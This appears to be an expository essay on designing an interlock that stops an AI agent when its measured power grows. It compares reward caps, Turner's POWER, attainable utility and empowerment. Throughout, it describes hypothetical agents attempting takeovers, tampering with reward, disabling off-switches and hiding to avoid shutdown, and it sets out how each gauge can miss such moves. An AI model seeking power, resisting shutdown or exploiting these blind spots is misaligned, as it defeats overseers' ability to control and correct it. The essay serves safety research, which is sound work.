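Holtman's cap on the reward per step, his defence against tampering, also puts a ceiling on U_p. He sets the cap, M, at a high estimate of what the agent could produce even if it drastically improved its methods, such as 5,000 clips. An agent that earned the maximum at every step would collect:

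M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 5,000 divided by 0.01, or 500,000. U_p can never exceed that figure, so an interlock set at or above it can never fire. (The honeypot button, which pays more than this, is an exception.)

A lower limit can still trip the interlock, but with the cap, a takeover must be more likely to succeed before it does. For example, a larger factory might make 1,000 clips a step without a takeover, giving it a U_p of 100,000, with the limit set at 300,000. A successful takeover would immediately yield a million clips a step, and a failed one would yield nothing. Without a cap, success is worth 100 million points, so the planner would attempt the takeover if its chance of success were above 0.1%, and the interlock would trip above 0.3%. With the cap, success is worth only 500,000 points, so these thresholds rise to 20% and 60%.

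The cap helps a lot here, because the agent no longer attempts a takeover that will almost certainly fail. But when the chance of success is between 20% and 60%, the agent still makes the attempt and the interlock doesn't stop it beforehand.

The two safeguards also work best with different values of M. M has to be at least as high as the best honest output, or the agent loses its incentive to improve. The interlock's limit has to be below M/(1 − γ), or the interlock can never fire. If M is only just above the best honest output, an excellent, honest factory might reach any limit low enough to work. A higher M leaves room for a limit between the two, but raises the reward for cheating. Holtman doesn't expect to find one value of M that suits the agent's whole lifetime, and suggests updating it through an input terminal. Whoever updates M should also check the interlock's limit each time.

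A projected chance to tamper with the reward signal raises U_p, as a takeover does, and can trigger the stop. In the formal model of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), tampering is the best policy whenever it is feasible, because a tampered signal gives a higher value than any genuine reward.

### Choosing the limit

Holtman bases M on an estimate of what the agent could produce, and engineers could choose U_max in much the same way. They would forecast the agent's performance in a good year without it doing anything alarming, convert this into discounted reward, and add a margin for swings in demand and errors in the agent's predictions. If the larger factory makes 1,000 clips a step and might reach 1,500 in a good year, the forecast is 150,000 points. A margin of one third gives a limit of 200,000, well below the ceiling of 500,000. The forecast shouldn't come from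 the agent's own current U_p, because the agent may already have found a plan that inflates it.

The size of the margin decides which mistakes the interlock will make. With the same takeover and the same cap as before, the planner attempts the takeover once its chance of success passes 20%:

| Limit | Steady honest output that trips the interlock | Chance of a successful takeover that trips it |
|---|---|---|
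| 120,000 | more than 1,200 clips a step | more than 24% |
| 200,000 | more than 2,000 | more than 40% |
| 300,000 | more than 3,000 | more than 60% |
| 500,000 | none | none |

A limit of 120,000 catches nearly every takeover before it starts, but it also shuts down the factory in any good year. A false stop loses some production and takes up someone's time, whereas a late one could kill people, so it seems right to err on the low side. The limit still shouldn't be so low that false alarms become routine, because managers who have restarted the factory after twenty of them may not check the next one carefully.

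An agent that merely becomes good at its job also trips the interlock. If it learns to tune its machines so well that output passes 2,000 clips a step, U_p is the same as if it had reached that output by threatening people. This is because U_p adds up every source of success, which was one of the reasons for using it. By Holtman's reasoning, such a stop isn't entirely a false alarm, since a faulty reward function does more damage when the agent is more capable, however it became so. But the company bought the agent hoping it would improve, and will want to raise the limit, perhaps step by step. Each increase lets the agent attempt takeovers that the old limit would have stopped.

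A warning before the stop would help with gradual improvement. Holtman suggests something similar for a different number, the sum of the probabilities that the agent will set off a burglar alarm or press the honeypot button at each step from 50 to 500 steps ahead. When the total passes certain thresholds, the safety system could shut the agent down or alert its overseers. The factory's owners could likewise ask for a warning when U_p reaches 160,000, which would give them time to find out why it was rising before the interlock stopped production at 200,000. They could also check both numbers. Better machine tuning should raise U_p without making a burglar alarm more likely, so if both numbers have gone up, the owners have a good reason not to restart the agent.

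## Can power be measured as the ability to reach many different goals?

The agent that cared only about a lamp could take over a power station while its U_p, its own expected score, rose by only about 1%. Measuring its average success across many goals would have revealed the takeover, because whoever controls a power station can also black out a city, sell electricity or heat a swimming pool, so that average rises a lot. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built a formal measure called POWER on this idea, starting from a prominent view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

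### The definition

The measure applies to a *Markov decision process*, a model world in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. In a world with a finite number of states, the POWER of a state s is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward that a perfect planner could expect to collect starting from s under a reward function R. If R were the agent's own reward function, V*(s) would be the U_p of a perfect planner. To calculate POWER, someone first chooses a probability distribution over many reward functions, which could include one that rewards full warehouses and another that rewards empty ones. E is the average over that distribution.

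R(s) is the reward for the present state, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction at the front converts a lifetime total into a reward per step. If γ is 0.9, one point at every future step adds up to 9 points, and multiplying by the fraction, 1/9, gives 1. Without the fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

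POWER avoids some of U_p's faults. If all the sampled rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and the number of points the programmers award per paperclip doesn't affect it. An agent that only learns to tune its machines should gain little POWER, because better tuning helps with few goals besides making paperclips.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with k doors, each leading in one step to a different permanent outcome. Each outcome has an independent random reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent's best plan is to go through the door with the highest reward, M, and collect M at every later step. These discounted rewards add up to γM/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M. The agent's POWER is therefore the average value of M, the highest of k random rewards.

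That average is k/(k + 1), because the k numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest number is one gap short of 1. One door gives a POWER of 0.5, nine doors give 0.9, and ninety-nine give 0.99.

Going from one door to nine raises the reading by 0.4. The next ninety doors add only 0.09, and nine hundred more would add 0.009. So the scale is compressed at the top, where an interlock has to distinguish a well-equipped factory from an agent that could run a country.

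Compression causes problems only when the calculation is inexact, as it is with real planners. Dividing an exact reading by its distance from 1 gives the number of doors, so a limit of 0.99 is equivalent to a limit of ninety-nine doors. But if a planner's plans always score 1% less than the best possible, ninety-nine doors give a reading of 0.98, which converts to forty-nine doors. This planner could never produce a reading above 0.99, even for an agent that controlled everything, so an interlock with that limit would never trip.

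Delay also lowers measured POWER. If the ninety-nine doors are at the end of a corridor that takes ten more steps and yields no reward, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces POWER from 0.99 to about 0.35.

### Power the agent hasn't discovered

When the factory agent in the earlier example works out its takeover plan on Monday night, U_p rises sharply, but POWER may not change, because V* assumes perfect planning. If the agent's world model already contained the facts that make the takeover possible, a perfect planner would have found the plan on Monday morning, and POWER would have included it then.

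With a high discount factor (γ), POWER may give warning too early to be useful. When γ is 0.99, an agent one certain step away from a state with a POWER of 0.99 already has a POWER of at least 0.98. The interlock might trip on the day the factory opens, years before the agent is clever enough to threaten anyone. If the designers raise the limit to prevent this, the interlock will not trip when the agent does become clever enough.

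Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some policy would pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the perfect plan for each goal with the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five permanent outcomes, but to reach two of them it must find one right action among an astronomical number. If rewards are evenly spread, the agent has a POWER of 0.5 at first, when it acts at random. This rises to 0.75 once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 0.83 if it also finds the other two.

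This second version is much better suited to an interlock. It would rise on Monday night if the agent could also use its takeover plan for many of the other goals in the average. It also depends on how well the agent plans, so someone would have to test the agent's planning for goals it has never pursued.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and cannot leave the one it enters. The left room has one place to settle and the right room has three. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four places, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in the right room. A patient agent would therefore go right for three quarters of these reward functions.

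Turner and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, so temporary rewards don't matter. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes. By swapping the labels of some pairs of states, it must be possible to match everything in the smaller set to something in the larger one. Neither set may share states with any other long-run outcome that could be optimal.

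If we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions make it best to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. This is because each function that favours the smaller set has a counterpart, produced by swapping the state labels, that favours the larger set.

In one position in the video game Pac-Man, moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game in a single final state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run possibilities open. Under most reward functions, the best policy is therefore to stay alive, though few of these functions resemble the game's normal score. Programmers often represent an agent's shutdown as a single final state too, and then the best policy under most reward functions is to avoid shutdown. This doesn't apply directly to Holtman's agent, because its planning world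 contains no state in which it is switched off, but the agent may still prefer plans that keep its other options open.

If the best plans for most goals preserve options, an interlock with a low limit will trip often, even when the agent's goal is harmless. A limit of 0.8 corresponds to four doors. A cleaning robot that could park permanently in any of five rooms has a POWER of 0.83, so it would trip the interlock before it started cleaning.

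But the best plan doesn't always lead to the state with the most POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a route leads to a state from which the agent can reach three permanent outcomes, with a POWER of 0.75. Another route leads to only two of them, with a POWER of 0.67, but reaches them sooner. The second route is best for two thirds of the reward functions, because the highest reward is usually at one of those two outcomes and the first route would take longer to get there.

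### Imperfect planners and trained agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems beyond perfect planners. It calls a decision rule *retargetable* if changing the rule's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In one example, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. The rule doesn't plan at all, but it picks B for five of the six settings. A rule that picks A whatever its setting is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli proved that, for most settings, retargetable rules lead to an outcome in the larger of two sets of outcomes. An agent can therefore tend towards states with more options without being a good planner.

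They also speculated that training works similarly, with different reward settings producing agents that have different internal goals. If so, most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied training more directly. They defined the *training-compatible goal set* as all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. These goals can value unfamiliar situations in many different ways. Under some simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar proved that the trained agent would probably avoid shutdown if given the choice in a new situation.

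### Doubts about whether agents will seek power

Thorstad (2024) objected in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent maximises its own reward function, not the shuffled versions of it. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a numerical example. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. If a state in another room had the value 3 instead, the agent would go to that room, but it would be a different agent. This is worrying only if the designers could easily have built that agent by mistake, and the theorem doesn't show that they could.

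Thorstad makes the same point with a moral example. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. If the true moral values of these four acts were shuffled among them, most arrangements would rank a harmful act highest. But nobody should expect a moderately decent person to harm her just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

This seems right, and Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of it. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also said their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad thought Turner and Tadepalli's speculation about training needed a separate argument, and that the speculation, even if correct, would apply only to agents that reinforcement learning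 describes well.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* found that agents with randomly selected desires favour certain kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found a preference for keeping options open, but denied that this would necessarily lead an agent to disempower people, since doing so might leave it with fewer others to interact with and therefore fewer options. Tarsney's doubts about prediction apply most to agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power takes resources and is risky.

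These objections concern what agents will do, so they don't show that a POWER-based interlock's readings would be wrong. A correct measure of an agent's power should include its ability to seize a power station, even if it has no wish to do so.

The same distinction answers another of Gallow's criticisms, which Tarsney quotes. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make power useful by definition, so the claim that it is useful is uninteresting. In a gauge, this link between power and usefulness is an advantage, because the reading should rise whenever the agent becomes able to achieve more.

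### Doubts about POWER as a gauge

One of Thorstad's examples against the theorems is more damaging to the gauge. It replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argued that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by telling them about it. If agents would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states they can reach is also weak evidence about whether they would avoid an ordinary shutdown.

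POWER overstates the influence of an agent trapped in Dreamland, whatever the agent would do. If Dreamland has ninety-nine sheep-counting states with independent random rewards, the agent has a POWER of 0.99, the same as an agent that could bring about any of ninety-nine different futures for the world. The interlock would stop a harmless agent because someone had described its situation in too much detail.

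Records of the past can cause a similar error. Suppose the factory agent keeps a log, and the programmers include the whole log in each state's description. Engineers then disconnect every machine. The agent can still write in its log, and every entry creates a new state with its own random reward. If the agent can choose among as many entries as it once had commands, and the log never fills up, its POWER stays the same.

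Tarsney identified a deeper problem, which better descriptions of the states can't solve. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. In another position, it can give any one outcome a 25% chance, and each of the other nine has a chance of about 8%. The better position depends on the agent's goal:

| Kind of goal | Chance of success when ruling out one outcome | Chance of success when boosting one outcome |
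|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes are good enough | 100% | 92% |
| Only one of the ten is good enough | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please", and proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the likelier choice of both. One could still calculate a number for every situation, and Tarsney suggests averaging, over all possible events, the highest probability the agent could give each one. But any such number must give some goals more weight than others. With the evenly spread rewards of the hall example, boosting an outcome has slightly higher POWER, at 0.57 against 0.55.

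This difficulty disappears for an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes, because it is in the best possible position whatever its goal. But an interlock has to trigger before an agent reaches that point, and the compressed scale makes it hard to detect agents that are close.

POWER can also be high because other people defer to the agent. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that any one of them could get a different topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. A factory agent with very obliging managers would also have high POWER. That reading would be correct, unlike the ones in Dreamland, because the managers might go along with a terrible suggestion. But it wouldn't show whether the agent had taken power away from anyone. Turner and colleagues said they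 didn't yet understand if or when seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

### Choosing the goals to average over

Designers can make almost any state look powerful through their choice of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function in the average rewards being switched off, the off state has the highest possible POWER. An interlock therefore needs a fixed set of reward functions that people have chosen for a reason.

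Harder goals can partly correct the compressed scale. Suppose each outcome in the hall example has only a 1% chance of being rewarded, with one point, and otherwise earns nothing. POWER is then the chance that at least one of the k outcomes carries a reward:

| Outcomes within reach | POWER with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | POWER with a 1% chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
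| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 999 | 0.999 | more than 0.9999 |

With the harder goals, the difference between the readings for nine and ninety-nine outcomes is six times as large. If a planner falls 1% short of the best score, the reading for ninety-nine outcomes would now be 0.624 instead of 0.630, which is about the correct reading for ninety-seven. Readings are still close together for larger numbers of outcomes, so the designers first have to decide roughly how much power is too much, then choose goals hard enough for the reading to change quickly around that point.

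Designers can deal with Dreamland by attaching rewards to features of the world instead of individual states. These might include the number of machines the agent controls, the money it can spend and the number of people who follow its instructions. All the sheep-counting states have the same features, so they would earn the same reward and count as one outcome. Log entries wouldn't count at all. But the designers would have to list every feature that matters, and the gauge would miss any kind of power they left out. That partly defeats the purpose of averaging over many goals, which was to avoid having to foresee what an agent might want to control.

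### The cost of the calculation

A planning agent produces U_p anyway, but POWER requires a separate plan for every reward function in the average. An interlock that averaged over 1,000 reward functions would multiply the planning work at every time step about a thousandfold. For the hall with nine doors and evenly spread rewards, a random sample of this size would typically give a reading within about 0.003 of the true value. Checking once an hour would reduce the computation, but a dangerous plan could then go unnoticed for up to an hour.

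Turner and colleagues released code that computes POWER for small worlds in which nothing happens by chance. The computation soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A factory described by only 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular machine is running, has more than 10^30 possible states. Learning to estimate POWER could take less computation. Turner and colleagues mention work by Tom Schaul and colleagues (2015) on learning regularities in how valuable the same states are under different reward functions. Errors in such an estimate would matter most near the top of the scale.

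Edouard Harris has tried such calculations with more than one agent in a series of AI Alignment Forum posts. The agents move around a *gridworld*, a board of squares. On a board of 100 squares, one agent can be in 100 positions, two agents in 10,000 combinations of positions, and three in a million. Each agent's prospects also depend on how the others behave, so the calculation needs assumptions about that behavior.

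In one experiment on a board with a complicated layout, Harris added a rule that two agents couldn't occupy the same square. When the agents didn't look far ahead, the rule strengthened "instrumental alignment", which roughly means that a position useful to one agent tended to be useful to the other. When they did look far ahead, it strengthened the opposite tendency, so a position useful to one was more often bad for the other.

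Designers of an interlock therefore have to include people in the model to learn what people would lose from an agent's POWER. They also have to choose the discount factor carefully, because a calculation that gives little weight to the future could suggest that people and the agent benefit from the same positions when they would compete for those positions over a longer period.

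## What other measures of power could trip the interlock?

Calculating POWER for a single position requires a separate plan for each of perhaps a thousand goals. Measuring how much one action changes the agent's prospects may take far fewer goals. Other measures use no goals and count the different results the agent could bring about, or just its money and computers.

### Changes in attainable utility

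The *attainable utility* of a goal is the discounted reward an agent could collect if it pursued only that goal, and did so perfectly. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, used it to make agents more cautious. They assumed that designers will often get a reward function wrong and want to correct it later. By then the agent may have broken expensive machinery, making the corrected goal and most others harder to achieve. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows yet what that is.

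Their agent has its ordinary reward function and a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which it doesn't pursue. For each possible action a in the present state s, it adds up how much the action would change the attainable utility of each auxiliary goal:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Q₁(s, a) is the attainable utility of the first auxiliary goal if the agent starts with action a. The vertical bars turn every change into a positive number. The agent divides the sum by its total attainable utility after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a number λ, and subtracts the product from its reward for the action.

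In an invented example, the factory agent has three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After buying a load of wire | After buying a second factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store as much steel as possible | 40 | 40.5 | 60 |
| Keep money in the bank | 50 | 49.5 | 30 |
| Keep the site quiet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the changes | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Sum divided by 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

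An interlock could use the bottom row directly. After the planner picks an action and before the hardware carries it out, the interlock calculates the ratio and switches the mode to "stop" if the ratio is above a limit such as 0.1. The agent can buy wire but not a second factory. This rule has no λ because the interlock doesn't weigh the change against the reward.

The second factory makes one goal easier by 20 points and another harder by 20, so without the vertical bars the changes would cancel out and the interlock would not detect them. Designers who care only about power could count just the increases, which gives a ratio of 0.2. Counting decreases too would stop an agent that was about to wreck its machines, but it would cause more false alarms.

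A measure that counts only decreases in attainable utility would not detect an agent that hides to avoid shutdown. Turner and his co-authors imagine an agent that expects its overseers to shut it down if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory instead, it can still pursue every auxiliary goal, so all its attainable utilities are higher than they would be if it were shut down.

Turner had published an earlier version of the method on the forum LessWrong in 2018. A commenter objected that penalising increases in what an agent can do could push it towards worse solutions than safety requires. The agent can do more after getting past whatever stops it, whether that is a signal from its supervisor, which it should leave alone, or an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove. An interlock has the same problem, and would sometimes shut down an agent for clearing a fallen pallet out of its path.

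### Choosing the baseline

Every measure of change compares the result of an action with some other situation, called the *baseline*. An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started work, but then changes that the agent didn't cause are counted as its doing. If steel becomes cheaper for everyone, the factory agent can achieve more than it could on its first day, and an interlock might stop it because of the price drop.

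Another baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. This removes the price of steel from the comparison, but it gives a penalised agent an incentive to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Once it has collected the reward, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

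Turner and colleagues therefore proposed a *stepwise* baseline. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the current state. After the rescue, the vase is whole in both cases, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it alone.

The strange incentives arise because the agent tries to keep its penalty low. An agent like Holtman's plans as if the interlock didn't exist, so it has no reason to put the vase back. A baseline that works badly in a penalty might therefore be acceptable in an interlock. Comparing with the first day would produce some false alarms, but it would also show how much the agent's power had grown over several years. A stepwise limit would miss that growth if it came in small enough steps.

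The stepwise baseline does help when an agent tries to keep power it is about to lose. Another commenter on TurnTrout's post imagined an agent that could almost certainly seize control, but that people were about to put in a box that would greatly reduce its abilities. They asked whether the method would penalise the agent more for seizing control or for letting people box it. TurnTrout answered that the penalty for seizing control would be larger, because the agent would end up in the box if it did nothing. A limit on the agent's total power might not catch this, since the agent may only be keeping the power it already had.

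A measure that looks only one step ahead can miss most of an action's effect. Suppose the overseers will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. An auxiliary goal awards one point for every step the agent is running, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under Turner and colleagues' formula, disabling the switch now has an attainable utility of 10 and doing nothing has 9, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is therefore only 1, although the choice is really between running forever (worth 10) and shutdown (worth 0).

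Their remedy is to compare longer futures. The agent uses a world model to project one future in which it disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, and another in which it does nothing throughout. By the end, it is running in the first and off in the second, so the measure shows the full difference. An interlock would need this version, and therefore a world model that predicts well over the whole period.

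### What the experiments tested

Turner and colleagues tried the method on five tiny game boards, each with a side effect that the agent's reward function didn't mention. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It earned one point for its task, and the researchers deducted two points, without its knowledge, if it caused the side effect. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The agent could do the following damage:

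- push a crate into a corner from which nothing could move it;
- bump into a person pacing back and forth;
- disable its own off-switch;
- rescue a vase and put it back on the conveyor belt;
- block a pallet that was on its way to a person.

They compared the full method with versions that lacked one of its parts, and with *relative reachability*, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach:

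| Agent | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5 | none |
| No world model, so it looks only one step ahead | 4 | off-switch |
| Counts only decreases | 4 | off-switch |
| Compares with never having acted | 4 | vase |
| Compares with the starting state | 3 | off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | 3 | off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | 2 | crate, person, off-switch |

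The off-switch test is the most relevant to power. Only two of the seven agents passed it: the full method and the version that used never having acted as its baseline. Both counted increases and looked several steps ahead. They also had perfect models of their tiny worlds, which no real agent has.

Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough on the board with the crate. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner stresses that such goals contain no information about what the designers want. Turner and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together.

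These boards had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game for studying side effects, and noted that attainable utility methods needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the side-effect score measures how far their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent.

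Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal here. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each picture of the grid into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of it was attainable from different situations, then trained on its real task while the researchers slowly increased the penalty. They compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

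| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, with few green cells nearby | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, with more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder agent, which lost points for any change to the grid, caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent in the second and third tasks. But it generally earned less reward, and in the fourth task, where the grid changes by itself, it usually earned none. The attainable utility agent lost few points for pushing crates around and putting them back, because such changes are easy to undo.

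Two results suggest that the measure isn't well understood. More auxiliary goals had helped in the tiny worlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving entirely.

Both sets of experiments test a penalty rather than an interlock. The agents learned to avoid actions with a high penalty, whereas an interlock would halt an agent that had not learned to avoid them. Testing how well an interlock works would require recording the ratio during many harmless and many harmful runs and checking whether any limit separates them. The damage in SafeLife is also the destruction of patterns rather than a gain in power, so the reductions in the table are weak evidence of whether the measure would detect a takeover.

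In the tiny worlds, reaching the goal ends the game and makes every auxiliary goal worth zero, so the last move of a successful run has a ratio of exactly 1. With λ above 1, the agent therefore never finished its task. An interlock with a limit below 1 would raise a false alarm just as the agent completed its work, unless the designers counted only increases in the value of the auxiliary goals.

### Starting with a tiny allowance

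These ratios have no natural scale, so designers have to decide how large a change is too large. TurnTrout's 2018 post suggests measuring changes in units of something small and familiar. The designers build a device that uses a little energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The change in attainable utility from sending that signal is one unit of impact.

The agent then gets an allowance of N units. Each plan has a score between 0 and 1, from which the agent subtracts the plan's total impact divided by the allowance. If one unit is 0.001 and N is 50, the allowance is 0.05. A plan with a total impact of 0.06 loses 1.2 points, so it scores less than zero however well it serves the agent's goal. Doing nothing never scores less than zero, so the agent will not choose the plan.

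Turner proposed starting with a very small N, raising it slowly until the agent does something useful, and stopping there, because nobody knows in advance what plans the next increase will permit. He accepted a critic's point that greedy people would be tempted to keep raising it, and he knew of no automatic way to find the right level.

The proposal depends on a gap between the allowance a useful plan needs and the allowance a catastrophe needs. If a useful plan needs 50 units and the least impactful catastrophe needs 500, people who raise the allowance five units at a time will get a useful plan long before they are in danger. If the catastrophe needs only 52, they could go from a useless agent to a disastrous one in a single step. One commenter doubted that the agent could do much within a safe allowance. For example, most actions make people slightly more or less likely to switch the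 agent off, and that alone could use up a small allowance.

The same procedure would be dangerous with an interlock like Holtman's. A penalised agent chooses the best plan that fits its allowance, so a small allowance leads to modest plans. Holtman's planner doesn't take the interlock into account, so it keeps choosing the plan it ranks highest, whatever the limit. If that plan is a takeover that needs 500 units, the interlock will stop the agent when the limit is 50, 100 or 400 units, and its owners will see an agent that never does anything. If they keep raising the limit until the agent acts, the first plan they let through will be the takeover.

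They would therefore need to find out what tripped the interlock each time before changing the limit. They could also use both devices, giving the agent an allowance that makes it choose modest plans and setting the interlock's limit somewhat higher in case the allowance fails.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty, λ, while the agent is running, and allows other scoring functions in place of attainable utilities. It uses conformal methods, which tune a threshold in response to observed errors and give a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers might set an interlock's limit similarly, which seems a good way to control false alarms. A long-run guarantee is less reassuring for takeovers, where even one is too many.

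### Empowerment

In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that doesn't require specifying goals. They were looking for what useful conditions have in common across very different creatures. Sugar helps a bacterium survive and move to new places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities, so each creature has more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that having more available moves is usually an advantage.

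Counting an agent's actions isn't enough to measure its power, because several actions may have the same result. Whether two results are the same depends on what you observe. Turning a page with your left hand or your right leaves the book the same, but you feel a different hand move. Klyubin and colleagues settled this by considering only what the agent's own sensors detect.

They treat the agent's next n actions as a message and its sensor reading after those actions as the message received. *Empowerment* is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the message can carry:

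empowerment = max I(next n actions; sensor state after n steps)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much the sensor reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the agent's sensors show random noise no matter what it does, its empowerment is zero.

If nothing happens by chance, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach. Suppose a robot can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor shows its position. With three moves on an open floor, it can reach 25 squares, which is about 4.6 bits. In a long corridor it can reach only 7, or about 2.8 bits. In a sealed cell it cannot leave its square, so its empowerment is 0.

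The stop rule would halt the robot when this number exceeds a limit. Suppose the corridor opens into a large hall. On the corridor's last square, the robot can reach 13 squares in three moves, or 3.7 bits, so a limit of 3.5 bits stops it one move before it enters the hall. Two squares further back, the reading is still 2.8 bits, the same as in an endless corridor. Empowerment therefore reflects new options only when they are within n steps.

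A larger n gives more warning but takes much more computing. With five choices per step, there are 125 sequences of three actions, nearly 10 million of ten, and far too many to list for a project that takes months. Like POWER with perfect planning, empowerment doesn't change when the agent invents a takeover plan.

Designers can also change the reading without changing the robot's power. If they add commands that each move it up to three squares, three commands let it reach 181 squares of open floor instead of 25, and its empowerment rises from 4.6 bits to 7.5. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli called empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", and this is an example. Measuring n in seconds instead of commands would solve this particular problem.

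An agent's sensors also limit how high its empowerment can go. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent on a grid could reach 41 squares in four moves, which corresponds to about 5.4 bits. But its sensor could have at most 20 states, so its empowerment never exceeded 4.322 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 20. In another experiment, with a 16-state sensor, the agent's empowerment reached the maximum of 4 bits at all six places tested when the researchers let it jump further. An interlock would give the same reading even if the agent could then jump ten times as far.

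Empowerment doesn't include effects that the agent can't sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. A factory agent without sensors in the river could poison the water without changing its measured empowerment. The designers could use other sensors instead, such as cameras that the overseers control, but they would have to decide where to put them.

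Empowerment also gives trivial effects the same weight as serious ones. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes it as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". An agent that can type 100 letters into a private notepad and read them back has about 470 bits of empowerment over those 100 steps, while an agent that can only decide whether a city has electricity tomorrow has one bit. An interlock based on this number would stop the first agent and not the second.

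### Counting money, computers and copies

All the measures so far require a model of what the agent could do. Counting what the agent has is much simpler. The factory's owners might allow their agent $200,000 in its account, ten servers, passwords to three computer systems and one running copy of itself. If the agent exceeds any of these limits, the interlock stops it.

An auditor can get all of these numbers from outside the agent. The bank has a record of the balance, the cloud provider has a count of running servers, and the access system has a record of which passwords work. The interlock can run on a separate computer, where the agent's mistakes about the world don't affect it. The interlock also works for an agent that has no explicit reward function or planner.

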